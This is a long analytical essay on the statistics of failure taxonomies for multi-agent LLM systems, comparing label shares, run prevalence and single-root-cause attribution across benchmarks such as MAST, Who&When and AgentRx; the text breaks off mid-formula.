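*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* breaks down its failure labels by system and model. ChatDev, a simulated software company, received 801 labels on 100 runs when it used CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, or about eight of the 14 possible modes per run. The label shares are 45% for specification, 35% for misalignment and 20% for verification, but these percentages don't show how many failure modes the average run had.

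It would be natural to conclude that verification is a minor problem here, involved in one failure out of five. But one verification mode alone occurs in 69 of the 100 runs. The counts for three single modes, one from each category, are 97, 93 and 69. If a mode occurs in 97 runs, 3 runs lack it, and likewise 7 and 31 runs lack the other two. Even if no run lacks more than one of the three modes, only $3 + 7 + 31 = 41$ runs can be missing any of them. So at least 59 runs have all three, and with them labels from all three categories. In general, for three labels that occur in $a$, $b$ and $c$ of $N$ runs,

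$$\text{runs with all three} \;\ge\; a + b + c - 2N.$$

The true number could be much higher than this minimum. In the constructed example, the same formula gives a minimum of $70 + 80 + 80 - 200 = 30$ runs, but 50 have all three labels. In the ChatDev batch, some of the 31 runs without that verification mode may well have another one, so the overlap between categories could be as high as 100.

The mode that occurs in 97% of the runs accounts for only 12% of the labels (97 of 801). No mode in this batch could have a share above 12.5%, because a mode can occur in at most 100 runs.

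The eight labels may describe far fewer than eight separate faults, because a trace in which a weak model produces unusable code probably gives the labelling model some reason to apply almost any label. The arithmetic holds either way, since the percentages are calculated from the labels.

MetaGPT with Qwen, another open model, looks like the opposite case. It has only 213 labels, and 61% of them are for verification. Someone who wants one verification figure for both batches has to decide how to combine them. Averaging the two shares gives about 41%. Pooling the labels gives

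$$\frac{0.20 \times 801 + 0.61 \times 213}{801 + 213} \approx \frac{160 + 130}{1014} \approx 29\%.$$

The pooled figure is lower because the ChatDev batch supplies 79% of the labels. Both figures are defensible. Pooling describes the labels, so the system with the most labels has the most influence. Averaging describes a typical system and weights every system equally, however few labels it has. Neither figure is the share of runs with a verification fault, which is at least 69% for ChatDev alone.

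Adding a batch of runs from a weak model that receives eight labels per run can shift the pooled percentages by many points, even though the systems already in the dataset behave as before. The Stanford version has 400 fewer runs than the 1,642 that Cemri and colleagues describe, and none of its nine combinations of system and model includes CodeLlama or Qwen. Percentages computed from it may therefore differ from the published ones even if neither set contains an error.

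### A benchmark that reports both figures

A few papers report percentages under two counting rules. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents build ten web applications from requirement documents, under ten ways of dividing the work. An automated grader tested each application against a list of weighted checks. The researchers assigned each of the 1,440 failed checks to one root cause. For each cause, they reported its share of failed checks and the fraction of runs with at least one such failure.

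| Root cause of the failed check | Share of failed checks | Share of runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete logic and edge cases | 32.2% | 88% |
| Missing feature | 23.8% | 75% |
| Login, session and permission | 11.9% | 46% |
| Prerequisite cascade | 11.0% | 39% |
| Security and transport | 8.5% | 78% |
| Other functional defect | 6.1% | 38% |
| Documentation gaps | 3.9% | 26% |
| Integration and interface wiring | 2.6% | 22% |

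The middle column gives percentages of failed checks, and each failed check has only one cause, so the column sums to 100%. The right-hand column sums to 412%, so the average run had failures of about four different types.

Security and transport problems, such as missing encryption, rank fifth by checks and second by runs. They affect nearly as many runs as incomplete logic does, but average less than a third as many failures per affected run. Ren and colleagues trace the security problems to the agents' failure to integrate with one deployment layer, and regard them as a near-constant deduction rather than as coding errors. That fits the pattern of a few points lost in almost every run.

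The "prerequisite cascade" row has the reverse problem. When a step such as sending a friend request fails, the grader skips every later check that depends on it. In one run, a single broken prerequisite accounted for up to 14 skipped checks. One fault can therefore add many entries to a count of checks but only one to a count of runs.

Which column is better depends on how success is defined. In this benchmark the score is a weighted sum of checks, and 86% of the failed checks still earned partial credit, so the share of checks is a fair guide to where points were lost. Ren and colleagues found that missing features and incomplete logic made up 56% of failed checks and a similar share of the lost points. With MAST labels, a run that gets the wrong answer has failed whether its trace has one label or eight, and no rule converts a label into a fraction of a failure.

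A high run prevalence is easy to over-read. Sebin and colleagues report that reasoning-action mismatch was present in 92% of the failed runs of Kimi-K2, an open model, on infrastructure diagnosis. That is about seven times the 13.2% in MAST's headline table for the same mode, but MAST's figure is a share of all labels. Kimi-K2's failed runs averaged 4.7 modes, so the mode's label share there is about $0.92 / 4.7 = 20\%$. This is still about 1.5 times MAST's figure, and the rest of the gap comes from the counting rule.

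The average number of labels per run can also mislead. Sebin and colleagues describe failures of Gemini 3 Flash as typically due to a single isolated fault, based on an average of 2.6 failure-mode labels per failed run. But if half of those runs had only one label, the other half would need to average 4.2. The full distribution, unlike the mean, would show whether "isolated" is right.

### From label shares to causes

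Much of the confusion comes from the word "failure", which can mean either a failed run or one of the faults that annotators found in it. People can easily mistake a claim about faults for a claim about runs.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on the limits of AI agents, write that specification issues and misalignment "accounted for the substantial majority of observed failures". They give approximately 42% and 37%, and attribute the remainder to verification and termination. They take these figures from the second version of the MAST paper and are careful to call them "one reported breakdown". The sentence is correct if "failures" means labels, but "the remainder" can suggest that each failed run belongs to only one category. In the constructed example, S and M have 65% of the labels and V has the remaining 35%, yet V occurs in 80%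 of the runs, and most of those runs also have a specification or misalignment fault.

Other papers go further and treat the sum as showing what caused the failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes 79% of the failures that MAST recorded to problems of specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model. The 79% is almost certainly the sum of 41.8% and 36.9%. The later version of the MAST paper would give 76.5%. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents model one another's knowledge, similarly claims, without giving a number, that most failures in the MAST data come from specification and coordination defects rather than from weaknesses of the underlying model.

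These percentages don't support the contrast between coordination defects and the underlying model. The other 21% of the labels are for verification, and MAST excludes model limitations by design, so it would attribute no share to weak models, however weak they were. In their introduction, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also count verification gaps as coordination defects, and under that definition coordination defects would make up 100% of the labels for any set of runs.

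The label counts suggest that the model matters a great deal. In the Stanford data, ChatDev averages about 2.2 labels per run with GPT-4o and 8 with CodeLlama, though the agent roles are the same. The tasks may have differed between the two batches, so this isn't a clean experiment, but Sebin and colleagues also found a gap between their strongest and weakest models. The data don't support attributing the failures to design rather than to the model, although better design could still prevent many of them, since a failure can depend on both.

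In their main experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov held one model fixed and compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 prediction-market questions. They cite the 79% only as motivation, so the results don't depend on it.

The most consequential misreading is to treat a label's share as the share of failures that a repair will remove. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for diagnosing faults in computer infrastructure, in which an ordinary program controls the order of the investigation and the language model only judges local evidence. In an appendix, the paper applies MAST to runs of a conventional agent, in which the model does both jobs, and charts the "prevalence rates across our trajectories". The chart gives 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% for the three categories, and all 14 mode percentages match MAST's published values to the decimal.

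The chart's percentages describe the MAST dataset, which comes from different systems on different tasks. They give each failure's share of all labels, not its prevalence, which is the share of runs in which it occurs. The same appendix reports prevalences for the infrastructure runs, and these are very different. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of the labels in the chart but occurs in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

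Jha and colleagues then argue that their design will "eliminate" the specification and verification failures, which "account for over two-thirds of observed failures". The two shares do add up to 67.7% (44.2% plus 23.5%), but a share of labels doesn't determine how many runs a repair would save. In the constructed example, S and V together have 65% of the labels, also about two-thirds. Suppose a repair removed all the S and V faults. If any remaining fault is enough to make a run fail, the 80 runs with an M label still fail and the repair saves 20. If instead each run failed only because all its faults occurred together, as in the sales report, the repair saves all 100.

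Their own comparison shows the effect of the new design without relying on the percentages. They tested both agents on 35 scenarios, three times each, and scored how accurately each agent identified the faulty component in a majority of its attempts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the new design raised the score from 74.3 to 92.1 with Gemini 3 Flash and from 8.6 to 86.1 with GPT-5.1. No single share of labels could have predicted both the gain of about 18 points with Gemini 3 Flash and the gain of about 78 with GPT-5.1.

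## The case for recording every failure mode in a run

The researchers who built MAST intended each failed run to receive every label that applies because, according to the third version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, failures in these systems compound and the root cause is hard to verify. In a blog post about their annotation tool, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) call its yes/no answers for each trace a "failure-mode vector" and use them to choose design changes. In their worked example, these changes were replacing a redundant agent with one the system lacked and letting the agents keep a memory of earlier steps.

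Any one of three corrections would have saved the sales report run, and a designer might want all three failures recorded because the best choice depends on facts that aren't in the trace. For instance, the developer might be unable to edit the planner because it is a third-party component, but able to change the reviewer's prompt in a minute. An annotator who records only the planner's omission doesn't tell the developer about the other two possible fixes. Other runs may reveal them, but not if the same faults always occur together and the annotator always records only the earliest.

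Other researchers have adopted the same principle. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) takes its four categories from MAST and calls them "non-exclusive". The most detailed example is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which builds a new taxonomy from about twice as many runs as MAST has.

### How hard the origin is to verify

If experts could reliably find the step that made a run fail, there would be less reason to record every failure mode. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired annotators, each with at least five years' experience in AI, examined traces of 289 runs from 121 configurations of multi-agent systems. Each annotator independently marked every step that led to the failure and wrote what the agent should have done instead, without guidance on what a correct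 run would look like.

Of the steps marked by at least one of the three expert annotators, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. So if one annotator marked a step, the chance that a given other annotator also marked it is about 48%.

Some of this disagreement is about what a good run would have been. In one example from In and colleagues, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. Only the first analyst will see a mistake, and rereading the trace won't resolve their disagreement.

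In and colleagues attribute the disagreement as a whole to differences in perspective, which probably gives those differences too much weight. Traces from the hand-built system averaged 33 steps and took each annotator about half an hour, so when only one annotator marked a step, the other two may sometimes have overlooked it. The figures also count steps rather than runs, so a run with one unanimous step and three disputed ones adds three disagreements to the total, even though the annotators agree about one of its mistakes.

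The result is also a problem for full records, because if two experts see no fault where a third does, someone still has to decide whether to record it. But annotators may find it easier to agree on which kinds of fault a run contains than on which step caused the failure. MAST's annotators agreed well on the kinds of fault after the group revised its definitions, whereas the three experts who tried to identify the step had no shared definitions to work from.

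### 3,211 failed debates

Pitre and colleagues studied debates in which several language models answer the same question independently, then revise their answers in later rounds after seeing one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence. Most of the debates had three, five or seven agents and lasted at most five rounds. A standard debate ended when the agents agreed. If they never agreed, a moderator picked an answer after the last round. Out of 7,300 attempts at questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The taxonomy comes from the 3,211 of those that went beyond the first round.

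The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, then summarized each failed debate and wrote three to eight short tags describing what had gone wrong, each with evidence from the trace. It assigned each tag to exactly one broad category, or to none if nothing fitted. The researchers merged near-duplicate tags and had the model propose narrower labels within each category. They also clustered the tags that fitted no category to look for missing labels, and subdivided any label that covered more than 600 distinct tags. They ended up with 26 narrower labels, three of which they split into 11 sub-labels.

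Each tag has one category, but a debate has several tags and usually falls into several categories. Pitre and colleagues want this overlap because a failed debate often has more than one cause. The agents may misuse a piece of evidence, object to it only weakly and then agree too early. The category of a behaviour also depends on its role in the failure. Drift in the group's answer is a consensus failure if it happens because the majority keeps changing, and a recovery failure if the group drifts away from the right answer, and both could easily happen in one debate.

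Pitre and colleagues publish the number of runs and the number of labels for each category, so readers can calculate either percentage:

| Category | What goes wrong | Share of runs | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group doesn't repair an error or keep the better-supported answer | 94.9% | 33.8% |
| Consensus | The group settles on an answer in a flawed way | 83.4% | 27.5% |
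| Coordination | Roles, moderator or protocol cause or worsen the failure | 53.0% | 12.3% |
| Tool and evidence use | Agents don't find, read or use evidence correctly | 44.5% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning | Agents misunderstand the task or argue badly | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| Communication | Agents don't share or challenge reasoning effectively | 14.2% | 3.2% |

The percentages of runs with faults in each category sum to 333%, so the average failed debate has faults from more than three of the six categories. It also has 4.7 labels. Both averages partly reflect the instructions, which required the model to write at least three tags for every debate. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt presupposes failure, and they used a different prompt for the successful debates they compared.

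The 94.9% figure for recovery is less informative than it looks. A standard debate stopped as soon as the agents agreed, so any debate that reached a second round had begun with a disagreement. If it then ended with a wrong answer, the group had failed to resolve its disagreement correctly, which is very nearly the definition of a recovery failure. The prompt also favored the two largest categories by asking the model to describe failed corrections and listing "failed recovery", "weak correction" and "premature consensus" among the tags to prefer.

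To check the labels, Pitre and colleagues had three people annotate each of 200 failed debates. Before seeing the taxonomy, the annotators described what went wrong in their own words, and 93.4% of the errors they described matched one of its narrower labels. They then saw the taxonomy and assigned every label that applied. The researchers measured agreement between annotators with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that two annotators both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator picks recovery, consensus and reasoning, and another picks only recovery and consensus, the index is 2/3. The index was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the narrower labels.

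Unlike κ, the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement, which is high when one category applies to 95% of runs. Two annotators who assigned the six categories at random, at the rates in the table, would score a little over 0.5. The human annotators' score of 0.82 is much better than that, but it makes their agreement look closer to perfect than it was. The automatic labels agreed well with the annotators' reconciled labels, with F1 scores (a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels) of 0.91 on the broad categories and 0.84 on the narrower ones.

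These scores depend on the intermediate steps. When Pitre and colleagues had models label whole debates directly, without the summaries and tags, the results were uneven and especially weak on the narrower labels. MAST's labelling model also reads whole traces, although it has only 14 modes to judge.

### Which errors follow which

Because the full record includes the round when each error appeared, Pitre and colleagues could look for sequences that a single label per run would hide. Reasoning errors and wrong framings are more common in the first round. Consensus errors increase in the second, after the agents have seen one another's answers, and failed recoveries make up a larger share of the errors in later rounds.

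For pairs of errors, they calculated lift, which is how often the later error appears once the earlier one has occurred, divided by how often it appears after the same round in debates without the earlier one. A lift above 1 means that the later error is more common when the earlier one has occurred.

| Earlier error | Later error | Frequency after the earlier error | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Tool result ignored | 11.6% | 2.79 |
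| Premature consensus | Correction ignored | 16.5% | 1.62 |
| Tool result ignored | Premature consensus | 70.7% | 1.37 |
| Correction ignored | Premature consensus | 60.4% | 1.22 |

The highest lift, 2.79, corresponds to a rise in the frequency of ignored tool results from about 4% to 12%. Premature consensus has a lift of only 1.37 but rises by more percentage points, from about 52% to 71%.

Premature consensus and ignored evidence are each more likely after the other. An annotator who always blames the earliest error would blame early agreement in one debate and ignored evidence in the next, though both debates may contain the same loop. This is a reason to record both errors. Pitre and colleagues suggest intervening at the point of early consensus, for example by requiring agents to check the evidence before they agree. They note that the sequences don't establish causality. The comparison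 accounts for the round and the length of the debate but not the difficulty of the question, and a hard question could produce both errors on its own.

Failure modes that often occur together don't always lead to one another. Premature consensus and persistent wrong framing (sticking to a flawed interpretation after someone has corrected it) each occur in about 60% of the failed debates and often appear together, but the lift between them is close to 1, so neither makes the other noticeably more likely to follow.

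### Overlapping labels and low correlations

If one debate can count under five of six categories, readers may reasonably question what each count means. Cemri and colleagues answered this objection by citing the low correlations between MAST's three categories, 0.32 at most, but even uncorrelated categories can overlap heavily. MAST's counts allow a more exact test.

For two yes/no labels $A$ and $B$, the correlation is

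$$r = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the run prevalences of the two labels and $p_{AB}$ is the fraction of runs with both. In the batch of 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama, one failure mode occurs in 97 runs and another, from a different category, in 93. At least 90 runs must therefore have both, and at most 93 can. The correlation depends on where in that narrow range the true number lies:

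| Runs with both labels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 90 | −0.05 |
| 91 | 0.18 |
| 92 | 0.41 |
| 93 | 0.64 |

A difference of three runs changes the correlation from zero to slightly more than 0.63, the highest that Cemri and colleagues found between individual modes. In every row, the two labels occur together in at least nine runs out of ten.

Recovery and consensus failures occur together in 2,523 of the 3,211 debates, or 78.6%. That is close to the roughly 2,540 expected if the labels were independent, although Pitre and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the two are entangled. The correlation is about −0.06, and it may be slightly negative only because every debate must have at least three tags, so one without a recovery tag has to draw all of them from the other categories. Most debates have both labels, but knowing that a debate has one barely helps predict whether it has the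 other.

Two labels can have a low correlation even when one is completely nested within the other. Suppose one label occurs in 97% of runs and another in 50%, and every run with the second label also has the first. Their correlation is only 0.18, the highest possible for labels with those prevalences.

The correlations between MAST's categories are all positive, so the categories occur together somewhat more often than chance would predict. The most likely explanation is that some runs, particularly those of weak models, go wrong in many ways at once. If each run belonged to only one category, in MAST's published proportions of 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%, the correlations would be between −0.38 and −0.61, because being in one category would rule out the others.

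The correlations are enough to reject a narrower objection, that the three categories are one thing under three names. Squaring 0.32 gives about 0.10, so a run's label in one category explains at most a tenth of the variation in another, and the categories carry mostly separate information. For the two individual modes with a correlation of 0.63, the figure is about 40%, so it is harder to rule out that they are duplicates.

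Overlap alone does not distort run prevalence, but duplicate names do. In the debate taxonomy, "sycophancy" covers agents that agree with another agent or the majority without evaluating the claim independently. A sub-label of premature consensus covers agents that agree because others agree. These behaviours are nearly the same, yet the first label appears in 1 run and the second in 1,053. Anyone who looked up sycophancy would wrongly conclude that it almost never happens in debates, because the labelling model had filed it elsewhere. Forcing each tag into exactly one narrow label prevents a tag from being counted twice, but the model still has to choose between near-synonyms.

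### Fourteen answers and one origin

The second version of the MAST paper made a stronger claim for its labels, stating in its discussion of verification that a failure is attributed "to its origin". This answered the worry that a broad verification category would take in nearly every failure. If annotators traced each failure back to where it began, they would put only the failures that began in verification in that category.

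But five ticks on a sheet of yes/no answers could result from 120 different sequences of events. Two invented runs illustrate the problem. The sheet for the sales report shows modes 1.1, 2.2 and 3.2. In the second run, the planner passes on the whole request, but the table has two columns that might contain refunds, and the analyst picks the wrong one without asking. The reviewer again checks only the totals. The report also lists the regions in the wrong order, against the user's instructions, but this doesn't affect the figures.

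The second sheet also lists 1.1, 2.2 and 3.2. But the trouble began with the planner in the first run and with the analyst in the second, so a better planner would have prevented only the first failure.

The labels don't look as though annotators decided where each failure began before filling in the sheet. On that more charitable reading, they would tick a verification mode only when they judged that the failure began there, and leave it blank when the check merely missed another agent's mistake. But the MetaGPT chess run has a verification label as well as one for the earlier mistake, and the ChatDev runs with CodeLlama average eight labels each, too many to identify an origin in any useful sense.

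The third version of the paper drops the sentence from its discussion of verification. The change fits better with the paper's statement that root causes are hard to verify, and with what the labels contain. In and colleagues also point out this limit, noting that MAST describes whole runs and so can't be used to test whether a method finds the step responsible. Pitre and colleagues never claimed that their labels identify where a failure began. They warn that the labels are not "single ground-truth causal explanations" and recommend them as evidence for debugging.

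### Choosing what to fix first

A developer with a complete list of faults still has to decide which to fix first. Sebin and colleagues say a good evaluation should show what broke, where it broke, and which intervention would help most. A MAST sheet records only what broke. Pitre and colleagues also record the round and the evidence, which provide much of the information about where it broke.

Starting with the most frequent label can work badly as a way to get the third, as the debates show. Recovery and consensus failures are by far the most common, which suggests changing how the agents argue. Pitre and colleagues compared systems that answered the same questions and differed in a single design choice. Increasing the team from three agents to seven, assigning explicit roles or adding a supervisor made no significant difference to the overall failure rate. Letting the agents retrieve documents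 cut it from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. Tool and evidence failures rank only fourth in the full set of runs, although they are more common on questions of this kind.

Retrieval also reduced premature consensus and wrong framing, even though neither label refers to evidence. Agents with the right document presumably had less reason to settle on a wrong answer. Recording every failure mode makes such side effects visible. A study that gave each run one label would have missed them in every run that received a different label. But nobody could have predicted the size or even the direction of the effect from the label counts.

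In and colleagues propose a different order of priority, ranking every step that any annotator marked by how many annotators marked it. Developers then begin with the steps that all three experts consider harmful. Language models can approximate this ranking. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each trace from the hand-built system and pooled its answers. The resulting ranking scored 0.44 on a measure of how well it matched the experts' ranking, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. Mixing models from different companies raised the score to about 0.5.

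The ranking keeps the full list and gives developers a place to start. But it favors mistakes that are easy to see, which may not be the ones that matter. Three experts would probably all notice an agent that calls a tool with malformed arguments, even if it corrects itself in the next step and the run fails for another reason. They might disagree about a vague instruction twenty steps earlier that misdirected the whole team. Agreement among annotators measures how sure people are that a step was bad, but a developer also needs to know whether the run would have succeeded without it.

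## The case for naming one root cause per run

Root-cause coding gives a failed run a single label, for the fault an annotator blames for the failure. Its defenders accept that most failed runs contain several faults. They object to counting them all because many later ones follow from an earlier mistake, so the total depends on how long the system kept running after it had gone wrong.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report counts in *AGENTRX* that support this. They marked every failure they could find in failed runs of three systems, then chose one per run as critical. They found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, 55 in 42 runs of a system that diagnoses cloud incidents, and 52 in 39 runs of a single agent on retail tasks. Magentic-One accounted for 35% of these runs but 73% of the failures. One of its runs had 22 failures, but two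 repairs might have been enough. WebSurfer, the browsing agent, failed nine times to find information for the requested date, and the Orchestrator, which directs the other agents, then kept proposing to get it by email.

Some annotation rules make the imbalance worse. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark every repeat of an unsuccessful query after the first attempt, so an agent that keeps retrying quickly accumulates marks. MAST is less affected because the answer for step repetition is "yes" after either two repeats or twenty, but a long run still has more chances to show each of the 14 modes.

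The practical argument for naming one root cause is that it gives developers a specific error to repair. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a method for finding decisive errors, calls them the most actionable point for repairing a failure, in contrast to taxonomies that mark every error. A developer with a list of nine faults has to choose one to fix first anyway, and a root-cause label makes that choice explicit.

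A root-cause label can also be tested. If a run is labeled as failing because the planner didn't pass on the refund requirement, someone can correct the planner, continue the run, and see whether it succeeds. Listing the modes a run shows, such as 1.1, 2.2 and 3.2, describes the trace without predicting what a correction would change.

### Who&When and the decisive error

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark in 2025 from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each of its 184 runs, annotators named one responsible agent and one decisive step. Several people read each log independently and then settled their differences by discussion.

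The definition of a decisive error compares the run with one that never happened. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\mathcal{I}_{(i,t)}(\tau)$ be the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$, with everything before that step unchanged. The set of corrections that would have saved the run is

$$\mathcal{C}(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\mathcal{I}_{(i,t)}(\tau)) = 0\},$$

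and the label goes to the earliest of them:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,\in\,\mathcal{C}(\tau)} t.$$

An error that the system fully repaired is not in $\mathcal{C}(\tau)$, however bad it looks in the trace, because correcting it would not change the outcome. The most visible error is not necessarily in $\mathcal{C}(\tau)$ either. If the final agent reports a wrong number that it received from another agent, the failure appears in the report, but the decisive error may have occurred many steps earlier.

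The first formula is a causal claim, and the second only breaks ties. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several agent–step pairs may qualify, and takes the earliest because the benchmark's annotators did.

Annotators usually imagine the corrected run instead of executing it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) notes that the reference answers in several benchmarks of this kind are all based on judgment, not on executed corrections. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label read off a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the run to the moment before the suspected error, change only that error, and continue the run.

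A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and continued from each one with a fixed program in place of a model. When tools failed at random 20% of the time, the restored copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring that too removed every difference. The final result never changed in this experiment, and they did not measure how such differences affect runs in which a model makes the decisions.

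### AgentRx and the critical step

Barke and colleagues annotated 170 failed runs for AgentRx, 125 from the three systems above and 45 from the MAST and Who&When collections. Their procedure keeps the full list of failures but counts only one per run. Annotators first mark every failure, including those from which the system recovers. They then pick the critical step, which is the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover, and assign it exactly one of nine categories.

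Annotators tell the categories apart using a checklist of yes/no questions for each one. The table gives each category's main idea and the answer that distinguishes it from similar categories.

| Category | What happened at the critical step | What rules out the neighbouring categories |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skipped, reordered or added a step | The goal was right and the agent had all the information it needed |
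| Invention of new information | The agent made up, altered or left out a fact | The agent relied on it for a decision, so harmless wording doesn't count |
| Invalid invocation | A tool call was malformed | The tool reported a syntax or format error, not a timeout or a login page |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a result | The agent had already received the relevant output |
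| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent pursued the wrong goal or broke a key constraint | The agent misunderstood the request, and no information was missing |
| Under-specified user intent | The agent went ahead without a necessary detail, or didn't ask for it | The detail appeared nowhere in the evidence so far |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do what the user wanted | The connection was working |
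| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy, login or paywall blocked the agent | The plan would have worked without the block |
| System failure | A service was unreachable or timed out | The agent's request was well formed |

A tenth option, "inconclusive", covers steps that fit none of the nine. The two most similar categories are adherence failure, in which the agent departs from a correct plan, and intent–plan misalignment, in which the agent misunderstands the request and plans accordingly.

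Naming one root cause per run makes systems with very different run lengths easy to compare, because each run counts once. Under-specified requests account for a third of the critical failures on the retail tasks and none of those in Magentic-One, where safety and access blocks account for 20.5%. If all 402 marked failures were counted instead, Magentic-One's long runs would determine the overall ranking.

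The checklist doesn't remove the overlap inside a single event, though. The planner in the sales report had information about the refunds but left it out of its message. This fits "invention of new information", which includes leaving out relevant facts. It also fits adherence failure if the planner overlooked the requirement, or misalignment if it misread the request. The annotator has to decide which applies, and the trace may contain only the message the planner sent.

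None of AgentRx's nine categories is for verification. An annotator who blamed the reviewer in the sales report would probably have to choose adherence failure, which also covers failures by agents that never review anything. Readers therefore can't tell from a table of AgentRx categories how often a checker lets errors through.

### The first upstream failure

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a rule for labeling the failures of coding agents, which write and repair software. An annotator reads each trace from the request to the end and records the first upstream failure that materially changed the run's chances of success.

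Jarmak's example is a run with four visible defects. The agent makes a wrong plan, edits the wrong module, runs a test from the wrong directory and then misreads the test's failure. If the plan sent all the later work to the wrong module, the run is labeled a planning error and the other three defects aren't counted. Some of the later steps may even have been reasonable, given the information the agent had. Jarmak argues that counting each defect separately gives too much weight to long runs and to systems that keep going after success has become very unlikely.

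To check a candidate root cause, the annotator imagines the step had been correct, with everything before it unchanged, and asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the way the trace shows. If it clearly could not, the step is a plausible cause. If it could, the step is probably a symptom, or the trace doesn't record enough to decide, and the annotator leaves the cause unresolved.

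Jarmak allows extra descriptive tags but counts only one first-upstream assignment per run when calculating failure frequencies. This is close to a compromise with multi-label coding. It separates describing a run from counting failures, which a single set of labels tends to mix up. Jarmak concedes that the evidence for the procedure is thin, because it rests on one observational study and one practitioner's method, and no controlled trial shows that it improves an agent system.

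### When every fault was necessary

In the sales report, correcting the planner, the analyst or the reviewer alone would have made the run succeed, so $\mathcal{C}(\tau)$ contains all three. Each satisfies the causal part of the Who&When definition. The label therefore depends on the tie-break, and researchers use different tie-breaks.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present a benchmark of 220 failed runs and define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later verifier fails to catch it, they blame the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until then. *DeFA* (2026) compares candidate steps by how directly each explains the failure. In its example, WebSurfer retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the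 resulting count. DeFA selects step 16, which is also the answer in Who&When.

| Tie-break | Step blamed in the sales report | MAST category |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest correction that saves the run | The planner's omission | Specification |
| Last chance to stop the failure | The reviewer's approval | Verification |
| Most direct explanation | Probably the analyst's sum | Inter-agent misalignment |

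People who agree on what happened in a run can still place it in any of MAST's three categories. Over many runs the effect is large, with verification's share of the hundred constructed runs going from 0% under the earliest rule to 80% under the last.

The same disagreement occurs over a real Magentic-One run. WebSurfer could not access some documents, so the Orchestrator handed the work to FileSurfer, an agent that handles files. FileSurfer downloaded a PDF to one location and then tried to open it at a path it had made up. Who&When labels step 3, where WebSurfer failed. Barke and colleagues label step 33, the made-up path, because the Orchestrator had worked around the earlier failure.

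They present this as a mistake in Who&When, but both answers look defensible. The run would not have needed FileSurfer if WebSurfer had reached the documents, and it would probably have got its data if FileSurfer had opened the right file. Both steps therefore plausibly belong to $\mathcal{C}(\tau)$, and Who&When's own rule picks the earlier one.

Barke and colleagues' wording contains the same ambiguity. They define the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one, but tell annotators to look for the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover". The planner's omission in the sales report was recoverable, since the reviewer could have caught it, but the system did not recover from it. The critical failure is therefore the reviewer's under the definition and the planner's under the annotation instruction.

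Jarmak picks the root cause by asking which agent was responsible for the check. In one example, a planner chooses an outdated interface, a coding agent implements it faithfully, and a verifier reports that the parts don't fit together. The planner is the first candidate, provided it had access to the current interface and no later step had the explicit job of checking for outdated ones. A verifier shouldn't be blamed just because it could have made a check that nobody asked for. This is a sensible rule for assigning responsibility, but it makes the label depend on the agents' instructions as well as on the trace. In the sales report, a reviewer told to "check the arithmetic" and one told to "check the report against the request" could behave identically, and their runs could still get different labels.

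An earliest-first search can also miss a later fault. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes tests on questions that take several rounds of document retrieval, with a fault inserted in a known round. Two methods repaired one round at a time, starting with the first, and stopped when a repair restored the right answer. When the fault was in the third round, both named an earlier round in 29 of 35 cases. Neither ever named the third round, because a limit of two attempts per run kept them from reaching it. But in those 29 cases, the methods still directed developers to a round that the researchers hadn't tampered with.

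### When two faults were each enough

The definition has more trouble with faults that are each sufficient. Suppose a user wants March sales for the North and the South. One agent gets the North wrong at step 3, another gets the South wrong at step 5, and nobody checks the report. Then

$$\text{failure} = N \vee S,$$

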